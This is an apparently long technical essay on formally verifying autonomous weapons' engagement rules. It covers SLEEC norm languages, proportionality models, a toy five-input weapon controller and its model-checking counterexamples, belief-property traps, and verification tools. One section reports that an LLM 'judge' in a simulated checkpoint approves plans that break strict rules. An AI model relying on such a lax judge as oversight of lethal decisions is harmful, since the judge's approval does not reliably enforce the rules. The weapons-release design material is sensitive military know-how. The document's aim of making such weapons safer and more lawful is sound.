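The curtain rule comes from research on SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language for writing these rules, which researchers developed with lawyers, ethicists and engineers. A rule has the form "when this event happens, then do that within so many minutes, unless ...". If several exceptions apply, the outermost one decides. An exception with no action cancels the rule and puts nothing in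 its place. In this language, the convoy order would need to end "unless hospitalNear then not Engage". The words "then not Engage" are easy to forget, and without them the exception would cancel the order to engage but not forbid engaging.

### What a measurement can settle

Some terms in an engagement rule, such as the checkpoint perimeter, reduce to a measurement. The measurement may be wrong, but everyone agrees on what it is supposed to measure.

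"Hostile intent" is abstract, and in SLEEC work stakeholders replace an abstract principle with a proxy that the machine can detect. For example, the user's assent stands in for autonomy. A proxy for hostile intent at a checkpoint might be a car that speeds up after a warning. Sensors can measure the speed, but a driver with a dying passenger may also speed up. Proving that the weapon applies the proxy correctly does not show that the proxy is good enough, so someone must judge that. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project as a proper outcome if its stakeholders cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, and a weapons programme should accept that outcome too.

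In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) try to express even proportionality in numbers. They condense NATO's targeting procedure into six steps: analyse the commander's goals, analyse the targets, compare the possible means of attack, assign one, carry out the attack and assess the result. In their hypothetical system, each legal test has its own module, so a commander could delegate one test to the machine and keep the others.

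The modules work with two numbers, the military advantage expected from an attack and the incidental harm expected to civilians. Three of the tests are:

- **Choice of target.** If several targets offer comparable advantage, choose the one that involves less harm.
- **Proportionality.** Reject an attack if its harm is excessive for its advantage. A ratio p marks the limit.
- **Minimisation.** Among the possible attacks, choose the one with the highest feasible ratio of advantage to harm.

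In temporal logic, the proportionality test could be written as G (engage → harm ≤ p × advantage), which a model checker can verify if the numbers have a limited range. The design also avoids two faults of Arkin's algorithm. The design compares the possible attacks instead of accepting the first that passes, and it repeats the tests until the attack takes place, so a change in the situation can still stop the attack.

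But the minimisation test can select the more harmful of two attacks. An attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2 has a ratio of 5, while one with an advantage of 4 and a harm of 1 has a ratio of 4. The test selects the first, although it does twice the harm. If the expected harm is zero, the ratio is undefined and the programmer has to add a special case.

Choosing the numbers is harder. Zurek and colleagues note that any commander would rather cause 5 civilian deaths than 10. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and reasonable commanders may disagree. The legal test is what value a reasonable attacker would have given to each side of the comparison in the same circumstances, which does not supply a value for p. Zurek and colleagues suggest that the weights might be inferred from many past cases, but this would show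 how commanders have decided, which may differ from how they should decide. A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents a formal model and an experimental verification of such a controller, but neither a proof nor an experiment can show that p is right.

Zurek and colleagues expect some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible soon, but think it may remain difficult to recognise when a civilian is taking part in the fighting. They want explicit rules for the legal tests so that people can later examine why the system chose an attack. They allow learned components elsewhere, which is the same split as in the two-layer weapon.

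### A toy weapon with five inputs

Consider a simulated aircraft with one weapon and one possible target. Its decision layer receives five yes-or-no inputs:

| Input | Meaning of "yes" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| authorised | An operator's permission for this attack is in force | Operator |
| believed_hostile | The label is "hostile" and its score has passed the threshold | Classifier |
| in_zone | The target's measured position is inside the mission area | Navigation and map |
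| seen_clear | The aircraft has searched around the target and found no protected site | Camera and map |
| abort | The aircraft has received an order to stop | Radio |

Its engagement rules are five "always" formulas:

1. G (fire → authorised)
2. G (fire → believed_hostile)
3. G (fire → in_zone)
4. G (fire → seen_clear)
5. G (fire → ¬abort)

Five inputs give 32 combinations, and the rules allow a shot in only one, when the first four inputs are "yes" and the abort input is "no". A model checker can test the program against these formulas and against EF fire.

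Rule 5 blocks the shot only while the abort input is on. If the radio sets the input to "yes" for a moment and then resets it, the weapon may fire afterwards without breaking the rule. A commander who wants an abort to end the attack permanently needs the stronger formula G (abort → G ¬fire). Rules 2 and 4 are belief properties.

None of the five rules covers proportionality. The toy weapon could obey them all and still kill a dozen bystanders in the street, because a street is not a protected site and the weapon has no input for bystanders. An operator would have to consider the bystanders before authorising the attack.

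### The trap of missing evidence

Suppose the designer had written rule 4 differently. Let B stand for "the system believes" and let near mean that a hospital is near the target. Both of these formulas look like a rule to protect hospitals:

- G (fire → ¬B near): it fires only if it does not believe that a hospital is near.
- G (fire → B ¬near): it fires only if it believes that no hospital is near.

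They differ only in the position of "not", but this decides what happens when the system has no information:

| Situation | ¬B near | B ¬near |
|---|---|---|
| It looked and found a hospital | False | False |
| It looked and found none | True | True |
| It never looked | True | False |

The first formula lets a system fire when it has no belief about hospitals, even if that is because it never looked, its camera is broken or its map is empty. The second formula requires evidence that no hospital is there. The toy weapon uses the second, so its input is called seen_clear rather than "no hospital reported".

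*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) replaces the safety property □¬bad, where □ is another symbol for "always", with □B¬bad. It explains the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula requires the agent to believe, at every moment, that nothing bad is happening. The explanation matches the weaker formula □¬B bad, which is true even of an agent with no beliefs.

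The difference does little harm in a general account of a method, but it could be serious in the file for a weapons review, because a contractor could prove the weak formula and describe it with the strong sentence. A reviewer who does not read logic can still ask what the weapon does if the sensor has been switched off since take-off.

The belief property from the start of this subject, that a weapon never fires at what it believes is civilian, also has the weak form. A weapon can satisfy it and still fire at everything it has failed to identify. Rule 2 of the toy weapon prevents this by requiring the weapon to believe that the target is hostile before it fires.

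Plain-language rules have the same problem. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) includes both forms in its rules for guarding a checkpoint. The first rule allows lethal force only if sensor evidence *confirms* hostile intent. The eighth limits the robots to observing and reporting if they *suspect* that noncombatants are present. A robot that has not looked for noncombatants does not suspect that any are present, so the eighth rule does not restrain it.

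The toy weapon's abort input is also weak. "No abort received" is true both when nobody has sent an abort and when an enemy is jamming the radio. The designer could add an input for whether the radio link is working and require a working link for every shot, or let the authorisation expire after a fixed time. Either change makes a loss of radio contact stop the weapon, but then an enemy can stop it by jamming the radio.

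Even under the strong form, the aircraft may have searched an hour ago, or from an altitude at which a clinic looks like a warehouse. Any conclusion about real hospitals still depends on the perception assumption.

### Checking the rules against each other

Rules can be faulty before anyone writes the software that follows them. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC that looks for such faults. It needs no model of the machine. It translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies a given set of conditions. Different conditions reveal different faults:

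- **Redundancy.** The tool looks for a sequence that obeys every other rule but breaks this one. If there is none, the rule adds nothing.
- **Vacuous conflict.** It looks for a sequence that obeys all the rules and also triggers this one. If there is none, the rules are consistent only as long as the trigger never occurs.
- **Situational conflict.** It looks for a history in which nobody has broken a rule yet, but every continuation breaks one.
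- **Too strict or too loose.** Users describe something the machine must be able to do, or something it must never do. The tool then checks whether the rules rule out the first or allow the second.

In one example of conflicting rules, the first requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and the second forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of the same request. The rules conflict only once somebody makes a request.

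The toy weapon's five rules can never conflict, because a weapon that holds its fire obeys them all. A conflict can arise once a commander adds an order to shoot, such as G (authorised ∧ believed_hostile ∧ in_zone → fire). If an abort arrives while all three inputs are "yes", the order requires a shot and rule 5 forbids it. Arkin's solution of always giving prohibitions priority would work here, but someone has to write that priority into the order by adding "seen_clear and no abort" to its conditions.

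A redundant rule can still be useful. A ban on firing near a certain hospital is redundant while the mission zone excludes the hospital, but becomes essential if someone redraws the zone to include it. In other cases, redundancy reveals a misunderstanding. The checkpoint rules of Solanki and colleagues require at least one robot or drone at every gate at all times. Another rule forbids redeploying all of them unless a confirmed threat requires it. The first rule forbids leaving the gates empty even then, so the exception can never permit a full redeployment. Both rules have "high" priority, so the priorities don't settle which rule should prevail.

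Feng and colleagues tested the tool in nine case studies on machines including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers analysed 233 rules and found 62 problems, roughly one for every four rules. Nobody has published a comparable count for the engagement rules in this work, but several people with different aims write those rules too, so a similar rate would not be surprising.

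The rules for a care robot described by Calinescu and colleagues have two of these faults. If a smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If the user falls, it must call within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls and does not assent, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must now call within two minutes and must not call for another three minutes. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute.

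The other fault is another case of the missing-evidence trap. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot treats silence as a refusal and does not call for help. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Weapon designers should likewise expect that correcting a rule can create a new task for the perception system.

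Calinescu and colleagues also describe SLEEC-TK, a toolkit that uses a model checker to compare rules in pairs, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set. A complementary tool uses a language model to help people understand and fix the faults. SLEEC-TK can also check a design against the rules. In one example, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall, and the counterexample shows it calling for help after five minutes instead of four.

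Some conflicts appear only when a rule changes during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies LEGOS-SLEEC to a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient limits consent partway through, the new consent rule forbids the activity that the monitoring goal requires, and the controller gets stuck. An operator who narrows the rules of engagement during an attack could cause a similar deadlock. The weapon should then hold its fire by default, but someone has to specify that default.

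A rule can also pass a model check because its condition never arises in the model. If an engineer leaves the abort input permanently at "no", rule 5 passes whatever the controller does. A verifier can guard against this by checking that the model can reach a state in which the first four inputs and the abort input are all "yes".

### Leaving the rules in plain language

All this work would be unnecessary if a machine could read the orders directly. Solanki and colleagues try this with language models in a simulated checkpoint. Besides the ten rules of engagement, they write ten rules about workflow and ten about what each robot or drone can do. A search program picks the three rules whose wording most resembles the incoming command. A language model receives these rules, the command and the current positions of the machines, and proposes a plan. The same underlying model, given a different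 prompt, then acts as a "judge" and decides whether the plan complies.

They tested four small open models on ten commands. Some were routine, such as moving a drone to the east gate. Others described unknown vehicles or lost surveillance, and one, an order to send everything to the east gate immediately, was a deliberate violation. They scored each mission in two ways. A "hybrid" success depended on the judge's final verdict, while a "strict" success required the right actions and full compliance with the rules.

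Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded in every mission on both measures, with an average response time of 4.17 seconds. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 80% on the hybrid measure and 70% on the strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest success rate and the longest average response time, 6.79 seconds. Its hybrid score was 50% in two categories, routine commands and recovering lost coverage, and zero in the other three.

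The perfect score is weak evidence. If each of the ten commands counted once, for ten percentage points, the published percentages imply that the policy-violation category contained only one command. That command broke the rule about keeping every gate covered, which is a workflow rule. None of the ten commands was a request for lethal force, so the study never directly tested the most important rule of engagement. Solanki and colleagues also acknowledge that all the tests took place in simulation.

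The paper's description of a typical case reveals a more basic problem. When an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, the search program selects three rules, but not the rule on lethal force, so the planning model does not receive it. The simplified sample prompt also rewords another rule, turning a prohibition into a task. The full list forbids entering restricted zones without a verified threat, but the prompt instructs the model to protect access points to the restricted zone.

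The gap between LLaMA's two scores shows that the judge can accept a mission that fails the strict test, so its approval is not a proof. Solanki and colleagues explain that if a model leaves gates uncovered, the hybrid evaluation may still accept the result because overall monitoring continued. That may be sensible in some situations, but it means the judge weighs the rules instead of enforcing them.

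A more capable judge would make fewer mistakes, but its approval would still cover only one plan in one situation, whereas a model check covers every situation in the model. That approval would not guarantee a correct judgment of the next command, or of the same command in different words. Using the same language model as planner and judge adds the risk that the judge will repeat the planner's misinterpretations. Solanki and colleagues cite research in which strong judge models agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, but those models were rating chatbot answers, and the remaining disagreements would matter a great deal in a decision to fire.

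Language models do have an advantage in handling terms such as "hostile intent" that nobody has managed to define in logic, and they may detect a circumstance for which the toy weapon has no input. A designer could use one to propose actions or warn the operator, and use explicit rules for the final check. As with Arkin's governor, the proof would then cover the final check whatever the language model proposed.

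*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal of November 2026, describes mission plans in which each executable clause pairs a paragraph of the written order with a fixed rule. The rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. The clauses that matter in flight run on hardware inside the aircraft, and if the radio link drops, the aircraft's authority expires at limits set in the plan. The proposal lists its formal specification and practical testing as open questions. The pairing would at least let a legal officer compare each rule with the order it came from, though the officer would still have to spot errors such as a misplaced "not".

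## Checking the decision logic: a worked example

To check the toy weapon's five rules, a verifier needs a model of the controller that reads the inputs and releases the weapon. The controller below works in ticks, the regular steps at which it reads its inputs and acts:

```
inputs, each free to change at every tick:
    authorised, believed_hostile, in_zone, seen_clear, abort

stored between ticks:
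    permit (starts off)

at every tick:
    ok          = authorised and believed_hostile and in_zone
                  and seen_clear and not abort
    fire        = permit
    next permit = ok
```

The value `ok` is on when the inputs meet all five rules. The controller stores this value as `permit` and fires at the next tick if `permit` is on. A designer might split the work this way because one program evaluates the rules and another operates the weapon.

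The model has five yes-or-no inputs and one stored bit, so it has 2⁶ = 64 states. The inputs can change to any of 32 combinations from each state, which gives 2,048 transitions. A model checker that starts with everything off reaches all 64 states.

### The forbidden shot

Rule 5, which forbids firing during an abort, fails after two ticks:

| Tick | First four inputs | Abort | Permit | What happens |
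|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All yes | No | Off | The controller stores permission |
| 2 | All yes | Yes | On | The weapon fires |

The three-phase controller had the same fault with its authorisation. An engineer who looks only at this counterexample might change the firing line to `permit and not abort`. Rule 5 would then pass, but the other four would still fail.

The design fires in all 32 states in which `permit` is on, whatever the inputs are. It breaks each rule in 16 of those states and at least one rule in 31. In the worst state, the weapon fires without authorisation, outside the mission area, at a target it has not classified as hostile, without having searched the surroundings, and while an abort is in force.

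The count gives every combination of inputs equal weight, but real inputs usually stay the same from one tick to the next, so it does not mean that 31 out of 32 shots would be unlawful. Most shots would obey the rules, and testers could fire the weapon hundreds of times without seeing the fault.

### The repair

The repair changes one line, so that the controller tests the conditions again at release:

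```
    fire        = permit and ok
```

The weapon now fires in exactly one of the 64 states, and all five rules pass. EF fire passes too, because two ticks in a row with every condition met lead to a shot.

The stored bit now has a different purpose, which is to require the conditions to hold at two consecutive ticks. A controller with `fire = ok` and no stored bit would also satisfy the five rules, but an input that was wrong for one tick could release the weapon.

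The repaired design still fails the stronger rule that an abort ends the attack permanently, G (abort → G ¬fire), because the weapon can fire again two ticks after the abort signal stops. To satisfy that rule, the designer must add a latch, a second stored bit called `stopped` that switches on at the first abort and never switches off, and add `not stopped` to the conditions. The model now has 128 possible states, and the controller can reach 96 of them and fires in one.

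### Eventually reaching a safe state

A controller with the firing line `fire = off` passes all five rules, since each restricts only what happens when the weapon fires. It fails EF fire, which requires the weapon to fire on at least one path. Spin, a widely used model checker, accepts a temporal logic that cannot express "on at least one path", so its users check G ¬fire, which says the weapon never fires, and hope that the check fails. If it does, the counterexample shows a permitted shot.

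A commander also wants an abort to have an effect. Call the weapon safe when `permit` is off, since neither design can fire in that condition. The liveness property is:

G (abort → F safe)

The repaired design satisfies the property because an abort turns `ok` off, and `permit` turns off one tick later. The first design also satisfies the property, although that design can fire on the same tick the abort arrives. The property allows a shot before the system becomes safe, so it cannot replace rule 5.

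An "eventually" property is violated only by an endless run in which the good event never happens, so the checker has to look for such a run rather than a single bad state. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides by Fisher and Dennis, describes the method. The checker negates the property, builds a small automaton that accepts only bad runs, and explores it alongside the system, looking for a run that both allow. For the toy weapon, a bad run would contain an abort after which `permit` stayed on forever. In a finite model, an endless run has to return to some state, so the checker can search for loops.

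A stricter version, G (abort → F G safe), requires the weapon to eventually become safe and stay safe after an abort. Without the latch, the repaired design fails this check. In one counterexample, the abort lasts a single tick and every condition is met from then on. The run then loops in a state where the weapon fires at every tick.

Liveness also depends on the controller continuing to run. If a verifier models the radio and the controller as separate processes that take turns in any order, the checker will find a run in which the radio takes every turn and the controller never reacts. Verifiers exclude such runs by assuming that the controller keeps getting turns, which is called a fairness assumption. The real weapon needs a mechanism that makes this assumption true, such as a timer that restarts a frozen processor.

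A failed liveness check can reveal faults that no prohibition covers. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports attempts to prove that a satellite's decision-making program would always eventually return the satellite to its path. The failed attempts exposed several bugs. In one, a new order arrived while the program was dealing with a broken fuel line, and the program tried to move the satellite to two places at once.

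### How freely the inputs may change

Leaving the inputs unconstrained gives the strongest guarantee. The proof then covers a jammed radio, a forged message and a classifier that changes its label at every tick, without assuming how likely they are. The drawbacks are a larger state space and possible false alarms, because the checker also explores input changes that could never happen.

Constraining the inputs reduces both problems, and some constraints are easy to justify. In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) checked the specification of a US military weapons control panel. One of its dials has the positions off, monitor and operate, and must pass through monitor to get from off to operate. Their model includes that restriction. They left most other inputs free to stay close to the original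 document, even where this allowed a pressure to make an impossible jump in one step.

Other constraints change the result, even though they look just as harmless. Suppose the verifier assumes that at most one of the toy weapon's inputs changes per tick. The model shrinks from 64 reachable states to 38, and the check still finds the fault in the first design. But Heitmeyer and colleagues assumed that *exactly* one input changes at each step. With that assumption, all five rules pass, but the repaired toy weapon can never fire because it needs the same five values at two ticks in a row. The assumption suits the control panel because each step in that model is a change of input, whereas the toy weapon's steps are clock ticks.

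A constraint can also hide the fault the check was meant to find. Rule 5 passes for the *first* design if the verifier assumes that no abort arrives while permission is stored. An engineer might instead write that the radio delivers messages only between firing cycles, which could exclude the same aborts less obviously.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* makes assumptions visible by putting them into the formula that the checker tests. For the toy weapon, the result would be:

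G (permit → ¬abort) → G (fire → ¬abort)

In the first design, `fire` and `permit` are always equal, so the assumption on the left is equivalent to the rule on the right. The proof is valid but worthless as evidence, because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A reviewer can see this from the formula but not from a report that rule 5 passed.

### State explosion

Suppose the aircraft tracks several vehicles at once. Each vehicle needs its own four inputs and its own permission bit, while one abort signal covers them all. With n vehicles there are 5n + 1 yes-or-no facts and 2^(5n+1) states. The last column assumes a checker that examines a million states per second:

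| Vehicles | Facts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 | Under a millisecond |
| 2 | 11 | 2,048 | 2 milliseconds |
| 4 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 41 | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 10 | 51 | 2.3 quadrillion | 71 years |

Real hardware has far more states. In his lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) gives the example of a single processor core's fastest memory cache, which holds 64 kilobytes. The number of its possible states has more than 150,000 digits. He says state explosion remains unsolved, although the situation is much better than it was 40 years ago.

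Much of that improvement comes from abstraction, which means checking a smaller model that omits or simplifies details. If the code that decides about vehicle 3 reads nothing about the other vehicles, a verifier can delete their 45 facts and check the remaining 64 states. Doing this for each of the ten vehicles takes 640 states instead of 2.3 quadrillion. This stops working once the vehicles affect each other, for example through a rule that the weapon may engage only one at a time.

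Abstraction can also replace a number with a few ranges, as the threshold already does with the classifier's confidence score. Heitmeyer and colleagues call an abstraction sound if it never hides a failure, and complete if it raises no false alarms either. If an abstraction is sound but not complete, somebody has to check each counterexample against the full model.

### The weapons control panel

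Their study is the closest precedent for checking a weapon's decision logic before anyone builds it. Operators used the panel to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch, which included opening and closing valves and doors. A contractor had drafted a specification for the panel's software, which officials expected to take about 15,000 lines of code. The specification described 258 variables: 108 inputs, 90 outputs and 60 internal ones. Twenty of the internal variables were latches, like `stopped` in the toy weapon.

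Heitmeyer's team at the US Naval Research Laboratory worked from a specification written by others. They scanned its formulas, converted them into tables and ran an automatic consistency check, which found type errors, missing cases and mismatched definitions. After the clean-up, 233 variables remained.

The contractor had also written six safety properties in ordinary English. One was that the launcher's vent valve must not open unless the pressure difference between the weapon and the launcher was within safe limits. With help from safety engineers, the team turned this into a formula requiring at least one of two pressure sensors to read between 7.7 and 15.3 at the moment the valve opens.

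A tool found that only 55 of the 233 variables could affect this property, and the team discarded the rest. Five of the 55 were real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, so the team replaced their values with ranges, using seven for a pressure sensor. The ranges could not determine the value of one true-or-false variable, which depended on the difference between two readings, so the team let it take either value. This kept the abstraction sound but made false alarms possible.

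Spin found a violation in under 30 seconds and produced a counterexample with five input changes. The specification allowed the software to open the valve while both pressure sensors gave dangerous readings, if the valve's position sensor had failed. The team replaced the ranges in the counterexample with actual pressures, ran it through a simulator of the full specification and got the same violation. Safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed that the violation was real. The whole exercise, including the translation, took slightly more than one person-week.

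This is good evidence that model checking can find a dangerous fault in a real weapon's specification with little effort. It is weaker evidence that the method can prove a specification correct, because Heitmeyer and colleagues say that the size of most practical specifications makes model checking more effective at detecting errors than at verifying that there are none. They also checked the specification before the program existed, and people operated the panel, so the specification contained no classifier or engagement rules.

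Experience with other documents suggests that even a careful reader might well have missed the valve fault. Two independent review teams had inspected the requirements for the A-7 aircraft's software. An automatic check of a revised version later found 17 missing cases and 57 places where the document allowed more than one outcome, all in a few minutes.

Writing requirements formally can also expose errors before any tool runs. Engineers at Rockwell-Collins found 24 errors in the specification of an example flight guidance system. According to *SCR*, which describes the Naval Research Laboratory's tools, they found a third of the errors while writing the formal specification.

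The American nuclear weapons programme has a similar interest. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a poster from Sandia National Laboratories, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues describe the safety requirements for the weapons' digital controls as "always/never" properties. They argue that testing can show that a device works, but only formal methods can ensure the absence of failure. Formal methods can do so only for failures that the model can represent. They add that many of these devices are simpler than ordinary commercial ones, which makes checking them more practical. The final check on an autonomous weapon's trigger could be simple too, if the designers keep it separate from everything else.

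### Choosing a tool

Model checkers differ in what they take as input and in how they search:

| Tool | What it checks | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | A model, storing states one by one | Processes that exchange messages |
| NuSMV | A model, storing whole sets of states as formulas | Logic with many yes-or-no facts |
| UPPAAL | A model with clocks | Deadlines |
| PRISM | A model with probabilities | Calculating how likely an outcome is |
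| Java PathFinder, AJPF | A Java program or a BDI agent | Code that already exists |
| CBMC | A program in C, for a limited number of steps | Embedded software |

Spin and NuSMV can both handle the toy weapon easily. Spin would list the first design's 32 firing states separately, while NuSMV can represent them all with the single condition "`permit` is on". NuSMV does this with a binary decision diagram, a data structure that explains much of model checking's success with computer hardware, which consists largely of yes-or-no signals. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1999), in *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction*, report that model checking had been much less successful with software specifications. One reason is that these diagrams can become unmanageable when a specification has just one or two integer variables, as Heitmeyer and colleagues note in the control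 panel paper, so engineers often have to simplify the numbers first.

PRISM becomes useful once the model includes classifier error rates. The toy weapon doesn't require PRISM yet, because checking each of the five rules only has to give a yes or no answer.

Program model checkers work on the program itself, so they don't need a separate model, but they are slow. Java PathFinder runs the program on a modified virtual machine that records every choice, then goes back and tries the alternatives. That machine is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine, and AJPF adds another layer to support agents. Fisher and Dennis report that checks take minutes or hours in AJPF, compared with seconds in Spin or NuSMV. A sensible plan is to explore designs in a faster tool, then check the finished decision layer with a program model checker.

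### When a pass misleads

A property passes vacuously if part of it makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025), a paper on the security of computer chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of a system where nobody ever sends a request. It also describes a test that replaces one part of the formula with "true", then with "false", and checks both versions. If they give the same result, that part makes no difference.

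The test catches a toy weapon whose abort input is stuck at "no". Replacing `fire` with "true" in rule 5 gives G ¬abort, which passes, and replacing it with "false" gives a formula that always passes. Rule 5 therefore passes regardless of when this weapon fires. The test also catches the weapon that never fires, because rule 2 passes even when "false" replaces `believed_hostile`.

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, found that vacuous passes often signal problems in the model, its environment or the properties. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers, so a contractor has little excuse for leaving it out. Some vacuous passes are harmless, though, such as when rule 3 passes because the mission area covers the whole map. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, point out that users may wait a long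 time for warnings that do not interest them. A person still has to read each of these warnings and record why it does not matter.

The model may also differ from the code. In the model, the controller reads all five inputs at once. A real program reads them one after another, so an abort could arrive after the program has read the abort input but before it fires. The repaired design would then still have the original fault, though in a much shorter window. Running the code in all 64 states and comparing it with the model would catch a missing "not", but it would miss this fault because the inputs don't change during each test. A program model checker can find it if the verifier lets the inputs change between instructions.

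Engineers can also keep checking after the weapon is in use. In runtime verification, a monitor compares the running system with its formal specification and can intervene when the system violates the specification. Luckcuck cites an autonomous car whose designers had proved that it keeps a safe distance, given a model of the surrounding traffic. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the car enters a safe stop mode. The monitor uses memory and computing time. A weapon's monitor would also have to detect the mismatch before the weapon fires.

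A tick in the toy model has no set length, so when the repaired weapon becomes safe one tick after an abort, that could mean ten milliseconds or ten seconds. If the controller reads the radio every 20 milliseconds and an abort signal lasts only five, the controller may never see it, and the model doesn't include this possibility. The control panel study also left out time. It assumed that the system finishes handling one input before the next arrives, and Heitmeyer and colleagues were still working out how to include time. A reviewer can find this problem by asking how long a tick lasts, how short a signal can be and how long the weapon takes to respond. If the answers matter, the verifier needs a tool that models clocks, such as UPPAAL.

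The specification may also lack a rule, and no checker reports a rule that nobody wrote. Fisher and Dennis list "Have we asked all the right questions?" among the open issues for their own method. The usual way to find a missing rule is to look at what the system does when it obeys all the existing ones. In the repaired toy weapon, `permit` stays on for as long as the conditions hold, so the weapon fires at every tick until it runs out of ammunition. One authorisation permits any number of shots, and all five rules pass. If the commander meant to allow only one, somebody has to add a sixth rule:

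G (fire → X G ¬fire)

Here X means "from the next tick". If every condition is met for three ticks, the repaired design violates this rule because it fires at the second tick and again at the third.

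## What has been proved about rule-following agents

The toy weapon makes one decision from five inputs. A more capable decision layer would also have to choose between plans, remember which ones it has tried and handle new orders while still carrying out old ones. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues have checked programs of this kind since about 2011, mostly for civilian aircraft and small robots. Their experiments show what a proof about such a program can realistically cover and how long it takes.

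### The method in five steps

Dennis and colleagues divide the work as follows:

1. Engineers write the decision-maker as a BDI agent and list every piece of information that can reach it from outside. For the toy weapon, this would be the five inputs.
2. A model checker runs the agent with every combination of this information. The result is a belief property, for example that the agent never fires unless it believes the target is hostile.
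3. The engineers write what they assume about the environment as separate logical statements and use these to derive further properties. The perception assumption belongs here.
4. If the agent program changes, the engineers go back to step 1. If they only learn more about the environment, they revise step 3 and keep the proof from step 2.
5. For a group of agents, they check each agent alone and combine the results by logical deduction.

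Step 4 suits weapons well because developers may retrain a classifier many times. As long as the set of labels stays the same, the proof about the agent still holds after each retraining, and only the assumption about accuracy needs new evidence.

As an example of step 5, suppose one drone looks for targets and another carries the weapon. A checker might prove that the first drone reports a vehicle only if it believes the vehicle is hostile, and that the second fires only at vehicles in reports it has received. If nobody can forge or alter a report, the second drone fires only at vehicles that the first believed were hostile. Checking the drones separately also limits state explosion. But the conclusion doesn't specify when the first drone held its belief, so the second could fire an hour later.

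### How AJPF explores the program

Most of the experiments use Gwendolen, an agent language that AJPF supports. A Gwendolen program is mainly a list of plans, each with a triggering event, a guard and some deeds. A plan for a weapon might start when the agent comes to believe that a vehicle is hostile. Its guard might require the belief that the area is clear, and its deed might be to request permission to fire. In each cycle, the agent reads new information, picks a plan whose guard is true and carries out the next deed.

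AJPF backtracks through this cycle as Java PathFinder does through an ordinary program. It returns to the points where the agent requests information and supplies a different combination each time until it has tried them all. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues compare this to exhaustive testing in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019).

The properties can refer directly to the agent's state, using five operators:

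| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Belief | The fact follows from what the agent believes |
| Goal | The agent has the fact as a goal |
| Intention | The agent has the goal and has chosen a plan for it |
| Action | This action by the agent was the last to change the environment |
| Percept | The fact is true in the environment, for example in a simulation |

The action operator stays true until something else changes the environment, which can produce results a verifier doesn't expect. For example, AJPF will report a violation of the property "whenever the last action was to fire, the agent believes it is authorised" if the authorisation expires just after a lawful shot.

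The percept operator can express a world property, such as "whenever the last action was to fire at a vehicle, the vehicle is hostile". AJPF can prove this property only if the simulated environment gives the agent correct labels, so the proof still depends on the perception assumption, which is now built into the simulation.

### Why the proofs are about beliefs

Fisher and Dennis's group checks formulas that restate "nothing bad happens" as a claim about what the agent believes. For a weapon, the exact position of the "not" in that claim matters, as the hospital example showed. Dennis and colleagues also check beliefs because they worry that users, and even the modellers, may overlook simplifications buried in a program that models the physical world. With a belief property, any assumption about the world appears in step 3 as a sentence that people can read and dispute.

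The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model that combines continuous physics with discrete decisions. These models become hard to manage when the decisions are complicated, so modellers often let the decision-maker make any choice. This produces false alarms about choices the real program would never make.

The belief approach works best when engineers can analyse the rest of the machine separately. Dennis and colleagues say that the control system is already trusted in many of the cases that interest them. This fairly describes an autopilot, but not a classifier that has to recognise civilians.

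### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The 2011 study used both Spin and AJPF to check a simple aircraft agent against three properties from the Rules of the Air. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended this to 23 properties. Eight formalise the Rules of the Air, with one rule appearing twice. The other 15 came from interviews with experts and concern airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it.

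The aircraft existed only in a flight simulator. Its agent, the Executive, decided matters such as when to taxi or divert, and it queried seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensors, the route planner and the link to air traffic control. For most of the checks, Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate.

Much of the content of the rules disappeared in translation. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. A second requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. All three became the same formula:

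G (believes intruder → F believes in emergency-avoid phase)

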